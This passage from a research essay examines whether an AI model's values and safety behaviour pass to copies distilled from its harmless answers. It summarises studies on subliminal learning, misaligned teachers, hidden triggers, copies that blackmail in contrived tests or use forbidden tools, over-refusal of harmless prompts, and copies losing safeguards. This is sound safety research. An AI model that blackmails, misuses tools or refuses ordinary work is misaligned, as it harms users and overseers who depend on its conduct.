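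But any assistant can write a sentence about its good intentions. In the table, the answer with the self-description still includes a command that deletes the refund records. A copy trained on many such answers might learn to talk about avoiding harm without changing what it does.

Putting both the choice and the reason for it in the code would probably work better. The script could skip customers with open refunds, and a comment inside it could explain why. A copier that kept only the code would then keep both. Comments are easy to delete, though, so a determined copier could still remove the reason and keep only the choice.

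### From customer records to poisons

The fourth premise asks the most of the evidence. A copy that protects customers' refunds might still explain how to make a poison.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained a Qwen model with eight billion parameters to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". None of the training examples contained a harmful request or a refusal. After training, the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, even under five types of attack.

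The effect of personality training on refusals is striking, but the experiment differs from copying in important ways. Merzouk and colleagues disturbed the model's internal activity during training so that it would learn to disagree even under pressure, which someone simply copying a model has no reason to do. The model had also already been through assistant training, so the method may have strengthened existing refusals. Training on reversed or shuffled answers could also lower the attack success rate, though it damaged the model's abilities much more. Some of the effect therefore seems to have come from something other than the personality the statements describe.

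Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, give a reason to doubt that values can be added late. They inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the documents used to train a small model from scratch. Models trained on the reflections throughout made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike any they had seen. Adding the reflections only in the final stage made models better at resisting attacks but didn't improve their choices in these dilemmas. A copier usually starts from a finished base model, so training on the teacher's answers happens even later. This doesn't rule out the proposal, because the copies in *Imprinting* were also finished models and their decisions did shift. But the weaker effect of late training suggests that the shift could be shallower than the teacher's own values.

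In their persona account, Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant is one coherent character in every context. A copy could be careful with databases but reckless with chemistry, and a user's prompt can change which character appears. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether something other than the character might steer the system.

Redwood Research describes a related possibility, in which a distilled model behaves like a mixture of different agents that all act alike on the training questions but differently elsewhere. Redwood hopes for this because such a mixture might be less dangerous than a single coherent schemer. It would be a problem, though, for a developer trying to pass on good values. If the ordinary answers fit both an assistant that cares about people and one that only cares about keeping databases tidy, the copy may act as either when someone asks for a poison.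 Including reasons in answers on many subjects would narrow the possibilities more than adding a very large number of careful deletion scripts.

### Training the teacher and testing a copy

Much of what is needed to train such a teacher already exists. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training an open model on a constitution, a written set of rules for its behaviour. The researchers first trained the model on documents about the rules and on example answers that followed them. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another model scored each answer against the constitution. The questions included mathematics, programming and general conversation as well as cases where the rules applied.

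To pass values on through ordinary answers, a developer could give the judge a different scoring rule:

$$R(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha\,h(x,y)-\beta\,m(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is how well answer $y$ serves the user who asked $x$, $h$ is how well it deals with harm the task could cause, and $m$ measures remarks about harm or values that the task doesn't call for. The developer sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a request to sort a list, $h$ is zero, so a remark about ethics can only lower the score. In the customer records task, skipping the open refunds raises $h$, and briefly explaining why might raise it further. The model's descriptions of itself would mostly lower the score, except when a user asks about the model or a decision it made.

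No one knows how many answers would need to show the values. The reflections that Minder and colleagues used averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55% of the training text. But half of the documents they annotated were harmful, and a copier's data would contain few such texts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers trained a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts, with some answers from another Gemini model and some from other teachers. For two unwanted traits, whether the trait appeared depended largely on which teacher answered roughly 5–10% of the prompts, which had some connection to the trait. For example, answers that mentioned dates influenced the model's tendency to doubt that the year was really 2026. A developer might therefore concentrate on harmless questions about subjects where real harm is possible, such as medicines, personal data, security settings and anything a user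 can't undo.

The developer would need to train a trial copy to measure what a copy learns from the model's answers, because a judge can only score the answers themselves. They would train the trial copy only on harmless answers, with any refusals removed, and compare it with a control copy whose teacher had $\alpha$ set to zero. Since the developer doesn't know which base model or which parts of the answers a real copier will use, they would need to repeat the trial with several base models, and with the reasoning or the explanations removed.

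In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, an independent researcher spent about $3 having a Gemma model answer 20,000 prompts and about $30 training a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers. A developer could therefore afford to test many versions of a teacher model, though small copies might not behave like a rival's largest model.

Searches of the published research found no developer or paper that has done all of this. *Imprinting* comes closest. It trained teachers to avoid harm and trained copies only on harmless answers. The copies chose harm less often, but their refusals did not change consistently. However, it trained the teachers on 22 short scenarios and did not deliberately use any of the three carriers. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes deliberately passing safety from one small model to three others by on-policy distillation, in a setting where whoever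 trains the copy wants it to be safe.

Wei and Shu (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*. They propose designing a model whose abilities depend on internal limits that keep its reasoning stable, so that a copy couldn't approach its ability without also approaching its stability. They report no experiments and keep the definitions of their main quantities secret. Values in ordinary answers lack this protection, because a copier can try to keep the abilities and filter out the rest. The cautious script in the example comes closest to having it, since removing the checks makes the script worse.

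### Costs to users and customers

People who ask for a database command usually don't want a lecture. The warning about refunds could save the shop from a costly mistake, but the sentence about the model's values is no use to someone who only wants to delete the records. The answers in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* averaged about 900 tokens, so adding 53 tokens to every tenth answer would make the total only about 0.6% longer. But regular users would soon notice a stock phrase, and even a short one could irritate them.

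Excess caution would be a more serious drawback. The model that Merzouk and colleagues trained refused 66% of a set of harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, up from 53% before training. *Imprinting* also tested scenarios in which only property was at risk. The harm-avoiding Qwen teacher took the practical option in 87% of them, compared with 92% for the original model. Such drawbacks would fall on paying users, while much of the benefit would go to people whom a copy might otherwise have helped someone to harm. A company under pressure from competitors has little reason to accept that trade-off unless its own users also value the extra care.

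A provider may also allow some customers to train small models on its answers, and those copies would pick up the same traits. A bank probably wouldn't mind if a model trained to answer questions about accounts also avoided harm elsewhere, but a studio that wants a model to write convincing villains might. The provider could offer customers who object a version of the teacher without the extra training, but copiers would then have a reason to seek it out, and the provider would have two models to maintain and guard.

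### Hiding the reasoning

A model's written reasoning could pass on its values better than anything else it produces. Before writing the deletion script, a model might consider who else relies on the records, whether the shop has a legal duty to keep them, and what happens to a customer whose refund is late. The script shows only the result of this reasoning. Wei and Shu note that reasoning is also very useful for passing on abilities, which is why companies hide it.

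Hiding the reasoning therefore conflicts with passing on values, which works only if the copy learns from the answers. But showing the reasoning may make the copy both safer and more capable, and a copy that is somewhat safer but much more capable could still do more damage.

A compromise might be to hide the full reasoning and show a summary that keeps the considerations about harm but omits the steps that solve the problem. The user would still see why the script skips some customers. But this probably wouldn't pass the model's values on to a copy, because whoever trains the copy could discard the summaries without making it less capable.

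US agencies recommend giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers. If the persona account is right, training on these deliberately misleading answers might make a copy less honest as well as less capable, besides withholding the teacher's values. Marks and colleagues use that account to explain why training a model on incorrect answers to medical questions can make it behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. Jiang's test of plausible wrong answers measured mathematics, programming and conversation, so it doesn't settle whether copies become less honest.

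### Passing on other values

The four premises apply to any values, good or bad. A government could require its companies to train models whose ordinary answers carried its political line, and anyone who trained a copy on those answers might give it the same political views without knowing.

Something like this can happen unintentionally. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, the researcher trained a small Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general questions. The Qwen model often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The Llama model then denied about 35% of the facts in a test on such subjects, compared with about 1% before this training. The result held after the researcher removed the only four answers that a filter had flagged as sensitive on China. Later work suggests that answers on politics in general may be responsible.

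Supporters of the proposal can reply that teachers already pass on traits this way, so a developer who ignores the matter still shapes copies, but carelessly. That is a fair reason to measure what a model's answers pass on, but a weaker reason to increase the effect on purpose, because people who use a copy haven't agreed to the teacher's values and may not know which model the teacher was. A developer could publish the values it trains for, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, and let outsiders run trial copies to look for other values. A copier who only read the training data would have little chance of finding them, since only four of the 20,000 answers were flagged.

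## Does a teacher's disposition reach a copy through unrelated answers?

A strict test of this question uses answers with almost no content, such as lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. This copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. *Nature* published the work in 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the copy named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a copy whose teacher had no favourite.

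Harmful leanings passed to copies in the same way. A misaligned teacher wrote number sequences, and its copy gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another test used data closer to what copiers collect. A teacher misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers whose reasoning looked harmless. The copy still became misaligned, while copies of well-behaved teachers did not. Neither the researchers nor their language-model classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

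The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and copy had different base models. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preferences through numbers to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Anyone who makes an unauthorised copy of a closed model such as Claude lacks its weights, so the copy has to start from a different model. The result applies more directly when a developer distils its own models, or when someone trains an open base model on the answers of an assistant built from that same base model.

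### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for this pattern. Its core takes a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the shared base model. Training gives the teacher its trait by changing these weights to $\theta_0+d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be all the outputs on the copier's questions of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of $f$ at $\theta_0$, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about $Jd$.

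The copy starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to close this gap. If its loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$s=\eta\,J^{\top}Jd$$

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its product with the teacher's own change:

$$d\cdot s=\eta\,d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd=\eta\,|Jd|^2\;\geq\;0$$

The product is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and the training step never moves the copy away from the teacher. It is zero only if the teacher's new trait made no difference to its answers on these questions. This is true whatever the questions are about.

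Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through one small step, of size $\epsilon$, that lowered some loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, so that $d=-\epsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}$. By the same product, the copy's step changes that loss by about $-(\eta/\epsilon)|Jd|^2$. The copy gets slightly better at whatever the teacher trained for, although none of the copy's training questions were about it.

In a toy model with two weights, the answers to the questions used to train the copy depend on $w_1+2w_2$, and the preference for owls depends on $w_1$ alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $w_1$ by 0.1, which also raises its answers by 0.1. Training the copy to match only those answers moves its weights by a step proportional to $(0.1,\,0.2)$. This raises $w_1$, and with it the copy's preference for owls. It also raises $w_2$, which the teacher's training did not change.

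If an unrelated model, whose answers depend on $-w_1+2w_2$, is trained on the same answers, its step is proportional to $(-0.1,\,0.2)$. Its answers move towards the teacher's just as well, but $w_1$ falls, which weakens its preference for owls. In general, if the unrelated model has Jacobian $K$, the relevant product is $d^{\top}K^{\top}Jd$, which can have either sign. This product makes sense only if the two models have matching sets of weights, and models from different companies usually don't. An unrelated model's answers also differ from the teacher's in many ways unrelated to owls, and much of the training closes those gaps.

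### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers one small step from the shared starting point, while real copying takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the result as local, because the Jacobian changes as the copy moves and later steps may no longer align with the teacher's change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes the same point about the copy's intermediate weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar one-step result and finds that the alignment also weakens when the copy trains on few outputs relative to the network's width.

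Whether the effect appears depends a lot on how the copier trains the copy. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. A teacher's preference for cats passed to the copy when the researchers used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the copies' preferences were no stronger than the original models'. Plain gradient descent also failed to pass on the preference, even when it fitted the data about as well as Adam, the kind of optimiser most developers use. A copier with a large budget may well train all the weights, so even a shared base model doesn't guarantee that traits will pass.

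The teacher and the copy don't strictly need to start from the same model either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and the data itself in small models, and found statistically significant transfer in every combination tested. Between different larger models, the transfer looks faint. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen copy and a Llama copy on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen copy named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama copy did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

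Hidden patterns in numbers are therefore a poor way to pass values to an unknown copier's model. But ordinary answers contain far more than numbers do, including choices of what to mention, how to reason and when to add a warning. Any language model could learn much the same thing from these choices.

### Teachers that accept or avoid harm

*Imprinting* tested ordinary answers of this kind. It used two sets of teachers, built from the open models Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The copies were three smaller models from different families.

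The researchers used Claude Fable 5 to generate the 22 training scenarios, each an unfinished sentence with two possible endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The speaker delays the change until the risk is gone in the harm-avoiding ending, but considers two percent low enough to go ahead in the harm-accepting ending. The researchers trained one teacher towards the harm-avoiding endings and another towards the harm-accepting endings. During training, they applied the same kind of internal disturbance that Merzouk and colleagues used, pushing each teacher towards the opposite ending.

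The two teachers and the unaltered original then answered the same questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. The researchers kept only the questions that every teacher could answer correctly, with one correct answer from each. This left 6,943 questions, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers trained the copies on the full answers, including the reasoning.

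The researchers measured the result with ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a model managing delivery vehicles can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite copies listed much the same advantages and risks. The copy of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies already used them. The copy of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe routes and gave a duty to minimise harm as its first reason.

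The table gives the share of such scenarios in which each model avoided the harm.

| Teachers built from | Copy's base model | Before copying | Copy of the unaltered teacher | Copy of the harm-accepting teacher | Copy of the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
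| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% |

With the Qwen3-32B teachers, the choice of teacher changed the copies' harm avoidance by 15 to 28 percentage points, and the copies always ranked in the expected order. The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 and Granite copies of the two altered teachers twice more, with different random seeds. Across all three runs, the gap ranged from 19 to 28 points for Qwen2.5 and from 17 to 24 for Granite. The effect is therefore not an accident of one run, although the table shows the run with the widest gaps.

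A shared starting point can't account for this, because Granite and Ministral come from different companies than Qwen. Mistral makes Ministral, yet the Ministral copies of the two Mistral teachers differed by only 6 points, less than half the gap between the Ministral copies of the Qwen teachers.

The Mistral teachers were weaker overall, and Granite learned almost nothing from them about harm, even though the two Mistral teachers differed by 27 points in harm avoidance, nearly as much as the 31 points between the two Qwen teachers. The researchers don't know why the Mistral answers passed on less. A developer might train a teacher successfully, confirm that its values had changed, and still pass on almost none of that change.

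Copies of the harm-avoiding teacher were also less practical when only property was at risk. In these cases, the Qwen2.5 copy took the practical option 85.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the copy of the unaltered teacher and 93.5% before copying. Compared with the unaltered teacher, the harm-avoiding teacher raised harm avoidance by 13.2 points and lowered practicality by 3.9 points in the Qwen2.5 copies. In the Granite copies, it raised harm avoidance by 6.9 points and lowered practicality by 4.5. Some of what the copies picked up was therefore general caution, more so in Granite than in Qwen2.5.

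The change didn't consistently affect the copies' refusals, but it did affect some other decisions. In a test where a model under pressure can use a forbidden tool, copies of the harm-accepting teacher chose the tool more often than copies of the harm-avoiding teacher when the tool's name sounded harmful. The results were less consistent when the researchers gave the same tool an innocent name.

The design has two limitations. The researchers trained all the copies with LoRA, and the owl-like effects seem to depend on that method, so the result may not hold when someone trains all the weights. Also, the comparison copy learned from a teacher that had no extra training. The researchers built another teacher with the same kind of training on harmless matters of format, such as how to write dates or distances, but they trained no copies on its answers. That teacher's harm avoidance hardly differed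 from the original's, so the training method alone probably didn't produce the shift.

### Which words carried the difference

The two Qwen teachers disagreed at about 2% of positions. To test whether those positions mattered, the researchers trained new copies without counting them towards the loss. For comparison, they trained other copies leaving out the same number of positions chosen at random.

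Leaving out the positions where the teachers disagreed cut the gap between the Granite copies from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen2.5 copies from 27.7 to 19.6. The copies' scores on new science questions didn't change significantly. Leaving out random positions instead made little difference. The copies therefore picked up much of the disposition from a small share of the text, though in Qwen2.5 most of the gap remained. Nobody has shown what caused the remaining gap.

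None of the 40 most common tokens at these positions had to do with harm or safety. Most were punctuation, formatting or words like "the" and "with". But some rarer words also occur in the sentences that the researchers used to train the teachers. When the harm-accepting teacher used "spread", the harm-avoiding teacher would have chosen something else 38% of the time. When the harm-avoiding teacher used "hold", the harm-accepting teacher would have chosen something else 39% of the time. The harm-accepting teacher had learned to treat "spread harm" as less serious than concentrated harm, and the harm-avoiding teacher had learned to "hold" a risky change. "Round" and "alone", which are also on the lists, occur in the training sentences too.

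This suggests that part of the signal came from the wording of 22 particular sentences. For example, a chemistry answer about holding a solution at 60 degrees might carry a faint trace of holding back. If so, training a teacher on a large and varied set of examples might leave a more general trace, or one too weak to matter. The experiment tried only one set of sentences, so the results don't show which.

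The disposition also passed through on-policy distillation, in which the copy writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. The Qwen2.5 copy avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios when the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers, and in 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. People copying closed models can rarely use this method.

### Traits that survive filtering

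The teachers in *Imprinting* had artificial dispositions. Models also have traits that nobody meant to give them, and Google DeepMind wanted to know why it couldn't remove some of these traits from its own training data.

Its researchers looked at three traits in Gemini. The model grew distressed when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and blackmailed people when a contrived test gave it the opportunity. To trace these traits, the researchers varied which model answered the 10,000 training questions from the open Olmo project. They always trained the copy from the base version of Gemini 3 Flash.

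The copy doubted the date and resorted to blackmail more when it was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro than on answers from the two open models that Olmo's developers had used. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the copies' scores again followed the teachers' scores. Negative emotion, however, fell when the questions changed and hardly depended on the choice of teacher.

Filtering the training data did little to change the copy's behaviour. The researchers deleted the 734 of 10,000 questions where one of the answers mentioned a date, and the copy doubted the date about as much as before. Deleting the 540 questions that led a model to play a role had almost no effect on blackmail, although which teacher answered them mattered a great deal. Even without the clearest examples of a behaviour, the remaining answers apparently contained enough for the copy to pick it up.

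The independent researcher who trained a small Llama model on Qwen's answers found the same thing in open models. He also trained a Qwen copy on 20,000 answers from a Gemma model that easily became despondent. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for negative emotion, and he removed the roughly 1,000 that scored 1 or more. The copy trained on the rest still averaged 0.68 in conversations designed to frustrate it. When he ran the judge several times and removed every answer it flagged even once, nearly 2,000 in all, the average fell only to 0.63. A copy trained on a Llama model's answers scored clearly lower than both. These effects are mild on a ten-point scale, and the Gemma-trained copy was much less despondent than its teacher.

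The teacher's tendency to blackmail passed to one copy but not to another. The teacher, a newer Gemma model, blackmailed in almost every run of the test. A Qwen copy with nine billion parameters did so in at most 1% of runs. But in Nemotron, a much larger model that had already been through assistant training, the rate rose from about 5% to 26%, and it stayed at 26% when the role-play questions were deleted. The researcher doubts that the Qwen copy was simply too weak to attempt blackmail, since both copies engaged with the scenario and both used tools erratically. A third attempt, with the small Llama model, was uninformative because the model couldn't follow the scenario.

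His result on political censorship is the largest transfer of the three. After almost no training on China, the Llama copy denied about 35% of documented facts, close to the roughly 44% that its Qwen teacher denied. The 90 test questions cover subjects such as Falun Gong, Tibet and Xinjiang. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* reports that its researchers chose them from a longer list because another Qwen model often answered them falsely. The test is therefore well suited to detecting Qwen models' falsehoods, and a broader set of political questions might have shown a smaller effect.

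### A case in which nothing passed

The company CTGT ran what looks like the same test and got the opposite result. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens many political subjects, to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. It then checked whether the copy had also picked up DeepSeek's censorship.

In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains how the team separated censorship of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss sensitive ones. The team wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a comparable foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, two famines under communist governments. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and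 foreign questions differed by 45 points. Every copy was within one point of its base model.

The measurement seems sound, because matched pairs are a better control than any in the Llama experiment and the judges' scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 96. But the two experiments differ in almost every other respect.

| | Qwen's answers to Llama | DeepSeek's answers to GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
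| Questions | 20,000 on general subjects | A few hundred at most, on finance |
| What the copy trained on | Whole answers | Corrections of about 100 tokens where the copy's reasoning went wrong |
| Copy's base model | Three billion parameters, no assistant training | About 120 billion parameters, a finished assistant |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Difference in score between matched questions |
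| Result | Rose from about 1% to 35% | Within one point of the base model |

According to a critic who quoted CTGT's write-up in the discussion below the post, the training data comprised 220 training prompts, 176 examples from the copy's own answers and 181 longer completions. Several readers thought the result was obvious, since nobody would expect corrections to cash-flow calculations to change a model's view of Tiananmen Square. cgorlla replied that companies mostly distil for narrow tasks like this one, so this is the case they need to know about.

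CTGT's finding that the censorship didn't pass to the copy is reassuring for a bank that wants a little help from a Chinese model. It is much weaker evidence about Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude, and it doesn't address safety directly. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models, left out questions that might trigger general safety rules, and didn't establish why the censorship failed to pass.

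The breadth of the questions and the state of the base model seem the most likely of the differences in the table to matter. A base model with no assistant training has to learn from the teacher's answers how an assistant behaves on every subject, including politics. GPT-OSS already had established behavior, and nothing in a few hundred financial corrections required that behavior to change. Nemotron and all three copies in *Imprinting* were also finished assistants, yet they picked up their teachers' dispositions. The *Imprinting* copies learned from nearly 7,000 full answers on a fairly narrow range of subjects. Finding out which difference was decisive would require changing the differences one at a time, perhaps starting with DeepSeek's answers to 20,000 general questions.

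### Hidden signals, inferred character or mild traces

Three explanations of these transfers are worth taking seriously, and they have different consequences for a developer who wants to pass on good values.

The first explanation is that the answers carry hidden signals like those in the owl experiment, meaningless patterns that push the weights of a related model in a related direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such signals work only if teacher and copy share the internal structures that turn a leaning into a pattern of outputs. Reordering the numbers or paraphrasing the text would then destroy the signal. The transfers through ordinary answers mostly don't fit this explanation. They crossed between model families, and the gap in *Imprinting* remained when another model paraphrased the answers. Google DeepMind also counts its own results as evidence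 against hidden signals, because its teacher and copy had different starting weights. Hidden signals may still contribute, since a few percent got through to Llama in the cat experiment, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points.

The copy may also infer from many answers what sort of assistant wrote them, an explanation called the persona account. In the simplest version, the copy recognises its teacher and recalls that teacher's reputation. The independent researcher tested this by removing every Gemma answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The new copy no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as despondent. So the copy didn't need the teacher's name to become despondent, though it could still have inferred a despondent character from the writing itself.

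Google DeepMind's results offer evidence both for and against the persona account. As the researchers replaced more of the other answers with Gemini's, the copy's doubts about the date grew smoothly, as expected if each answer added a little evidence about a character. But if the copy had inferred a single Gemini-like character, it should have picked up all three traits, including negative emotion, which it didn't. The copies also doubted the date less and blackmailed more than their teacher did. If the persona account is right, copies must infer a character piece by piece, so a developer can't assume that a copy with one good trait will have the others.

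The simplest explanation is that filters miss mild or related forms of the behaviour. Of the answers that only the stricter filter for negative emotion caught, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10, so there were many mildly negative answers near the threshold and probably more below it. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that tendency can show in answers that no filter for blackmail would catch. Qwen's answers on politics in general could have passed on its behaviour in the same way.

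This explanation fits the most cases, but it is hard to refute. Whenever a copy picks up a trait despite filtering, one can suppose that the filter missed fainter signs of it. The explanation also overlaps with the persona account, since a faintly gloomy answer is evidence of a gloomy character. The two accounts differ mainly in how far the trait should spread. If copies learn only from neighbouring examples, careful advice about databases should make them careful with data and perhaps with money, but there is no reason to expect much change in how they respond to a request for a poison. If they infer a character from the advice, their response to that request could change too.

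Either account is better for a developer than hidden signals would be. Under both, a trait can reach a copy with an unrelated base model, and the developer can strengthen the trait by having the teacher show it more clearly and in more kinds of answer.

### Whether good traits pass as easily

Most of the traits in these studies are undesirable, such as despondency, blackmail, censorship and general misalignment. This may reflect researchers' interest in dangers more than any tendency of bad traits to transfer more easily. The theorem implies no such tendency, because the term $|Jd|^2$ is the same size whether the teacher's change was for better or worse.

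Some evidence suggests that useful traits can pass through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that copies could become better at counting letters this way, and could also pick up a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat in multi-step tasks. The effect was sensitive to details of the set-up, and counting letters is a skill rather than a value.

*Imprinting* allows a more direct comparison because it shifted the same disposition in both directions. Compared with a copy trained on the unaltered Qwen teacher's answers, the Qwen2.5 copy gained 13.2 points of harm avoidance from the harm-avoiding teacher and lost 14.6 from the harm-accepting one. Ministral gained 9.1 and lost 6.1, and Granite gained 6.9 and lost 16.6. On the whole, the copies moved slightly more towards accepting harm, but training had also changed the harm-accepting teacher more, lowering its score by 26 points while raising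 the harm-avoiding teacher's by only 6. Relative to the change in the teacher, harm avoidance passed to the copies at least as well as harm acceptance.

It is odd that the copies gained more than their teacher did, and a simple ratio between the two gains probably means little. Perhaps training changed the harm-avoiding teacher's writing far more than its choices on this test. The Mistral teachers provide a check because training had moved them by more similar amounts, 11 points up and 16 down. With these teachers, the Qwen2.5 copy gained 17.7 points from the harm-avoiding one, while the harm-accepting one did not lower its harm avoidance. Ministral gained 5.1 points from the harm-avoiding teacher and lost 0.9 from the harm-accepting one.

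When the teacher only scored the copy's own answers, the harm-accepting disposition transferred more strongly than the harm-avoiding one. Compared with the unaltered teacher, the harm-accepting teacher lowered the Qwen2.5 copy's harm avoidance by about 7 points, while the harm-avoiding teacher raised it by less than half a point. In Granite, the fall was 6 points and the rise was 3, though in one of the three runs the unaltered teacher produced a more harm-avoiding copy than the harm-avoiding teacher did. These results suggest that a good disposition spreads less reliably when the copy never trains on the teacher's own text, but they don't support the idea that only bad dispositions spread.

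In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety of two teachers to varying degrees and trained copies only on harmless data. The weakness passed on in both cases, but with Llama-2 only once the change in the teacher exceeded a sharp threshold. If good dispositions have thresholds too, a teacher that was only slightly more careful than its rivals might not make its copies any more careful.

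The gains are also modest. The most careful copy in *Imprinting* still chose the harmful option, or gave no clear answer, in 41% of the scenarios. Much of the improvement over the base models didn't come from the special training. Training on the unaltered Qwen3-32B's answers to science questions raised harm avoidance by 10 points in Qwen2.5, 11 in Ministral and 21 in Granite. Practice at careful reasoning can't be the only cause, because the unaltered Mistral teacher's step-by-step answers to the same kind of questions lowered harm avoidance in two of the three models. Before any extra training, Qwen3-32B avoided harm more often than the Mistral teacher (51% of scenarios against 37%), and its copies may have moved towards its behaviour.

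## Do refusals survive in copies trained on harmless answers?

Ordinary answers can pass on a tendency towards or away from harm, even between models from different companies, but the evidence that they pass on refusals is weaker. Several teams have trained copies on harmless answers and tested them with harmful requests. Many of these copies refused less often than the models they started from, and none clearly learned its teacher's refusals.

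### Answers from a medical model

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical model Meditron-7B using only harmless questions. Meditron-7B is open, but they treated it as closed. They asked it 48,000 questions from public medical question sets, then used LoRA to train Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. They estimate that the copy cost about $12.

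They then gave the teacher, the base model and the copy 50 harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a medical licence. The teacher, Meditron, answered 14% of them instead of refusing. The base model, Llama-3, answered 78%, and the copy answered 94%. The copy did not pick up Meditron's refusals, and it lost most of the few that its base model had.

A second measure, a safety classifier, marked 66% of Meditron's responses as unsafe, compared with 46% of Llama-3's and 86% of the copy's. If Meditron really declined 86% of the requests, the classifier must have marked many of its refusals as unsafe, so at least one of the two measures is unreliable. By the classifier's count, Meditron, the teacher, was less safe than Llama-3, the base model, so some of the copy's failures may have come from Meditron. The published counts are consistent with this, since the copy gave unsafe responses to all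 33 requests where Meditron did, but it also gave them to eight where neither Meditron nor Llama-3 did.

Jahan and Sun also ran a larger test with 5,000 machine-written harmful prompts. The classifier marked 49% of Meditron's responses as unsafe, 48% of Llama-3's and 65% of the copy's. The teacher and the base model were about equally safe, so the copy can't have become less safe through moving towards its teacher's average alone. Training on more answers also seemed to make copies less safe. On the 50 requests, a copy trained on 5,000 answers gave unsafe responses 76% of the time, and one trained on 10,000 did so 86% of the time.

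The experiment had no copy trained on another source's answers to the same questions, so it can't show whether Meditron's answers were worse for safety than other medical text would have been. Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transferred while safety didn't, but they judged skill by how closely the copy's answers resembled Meditron's. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the copy's answers were less like Meditron's than Llama-3's had been before this training (0.42 against 0.50). The study is therefore better evidence that the copy lost safeguards than that it gained medical skill.

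### Models that already refused

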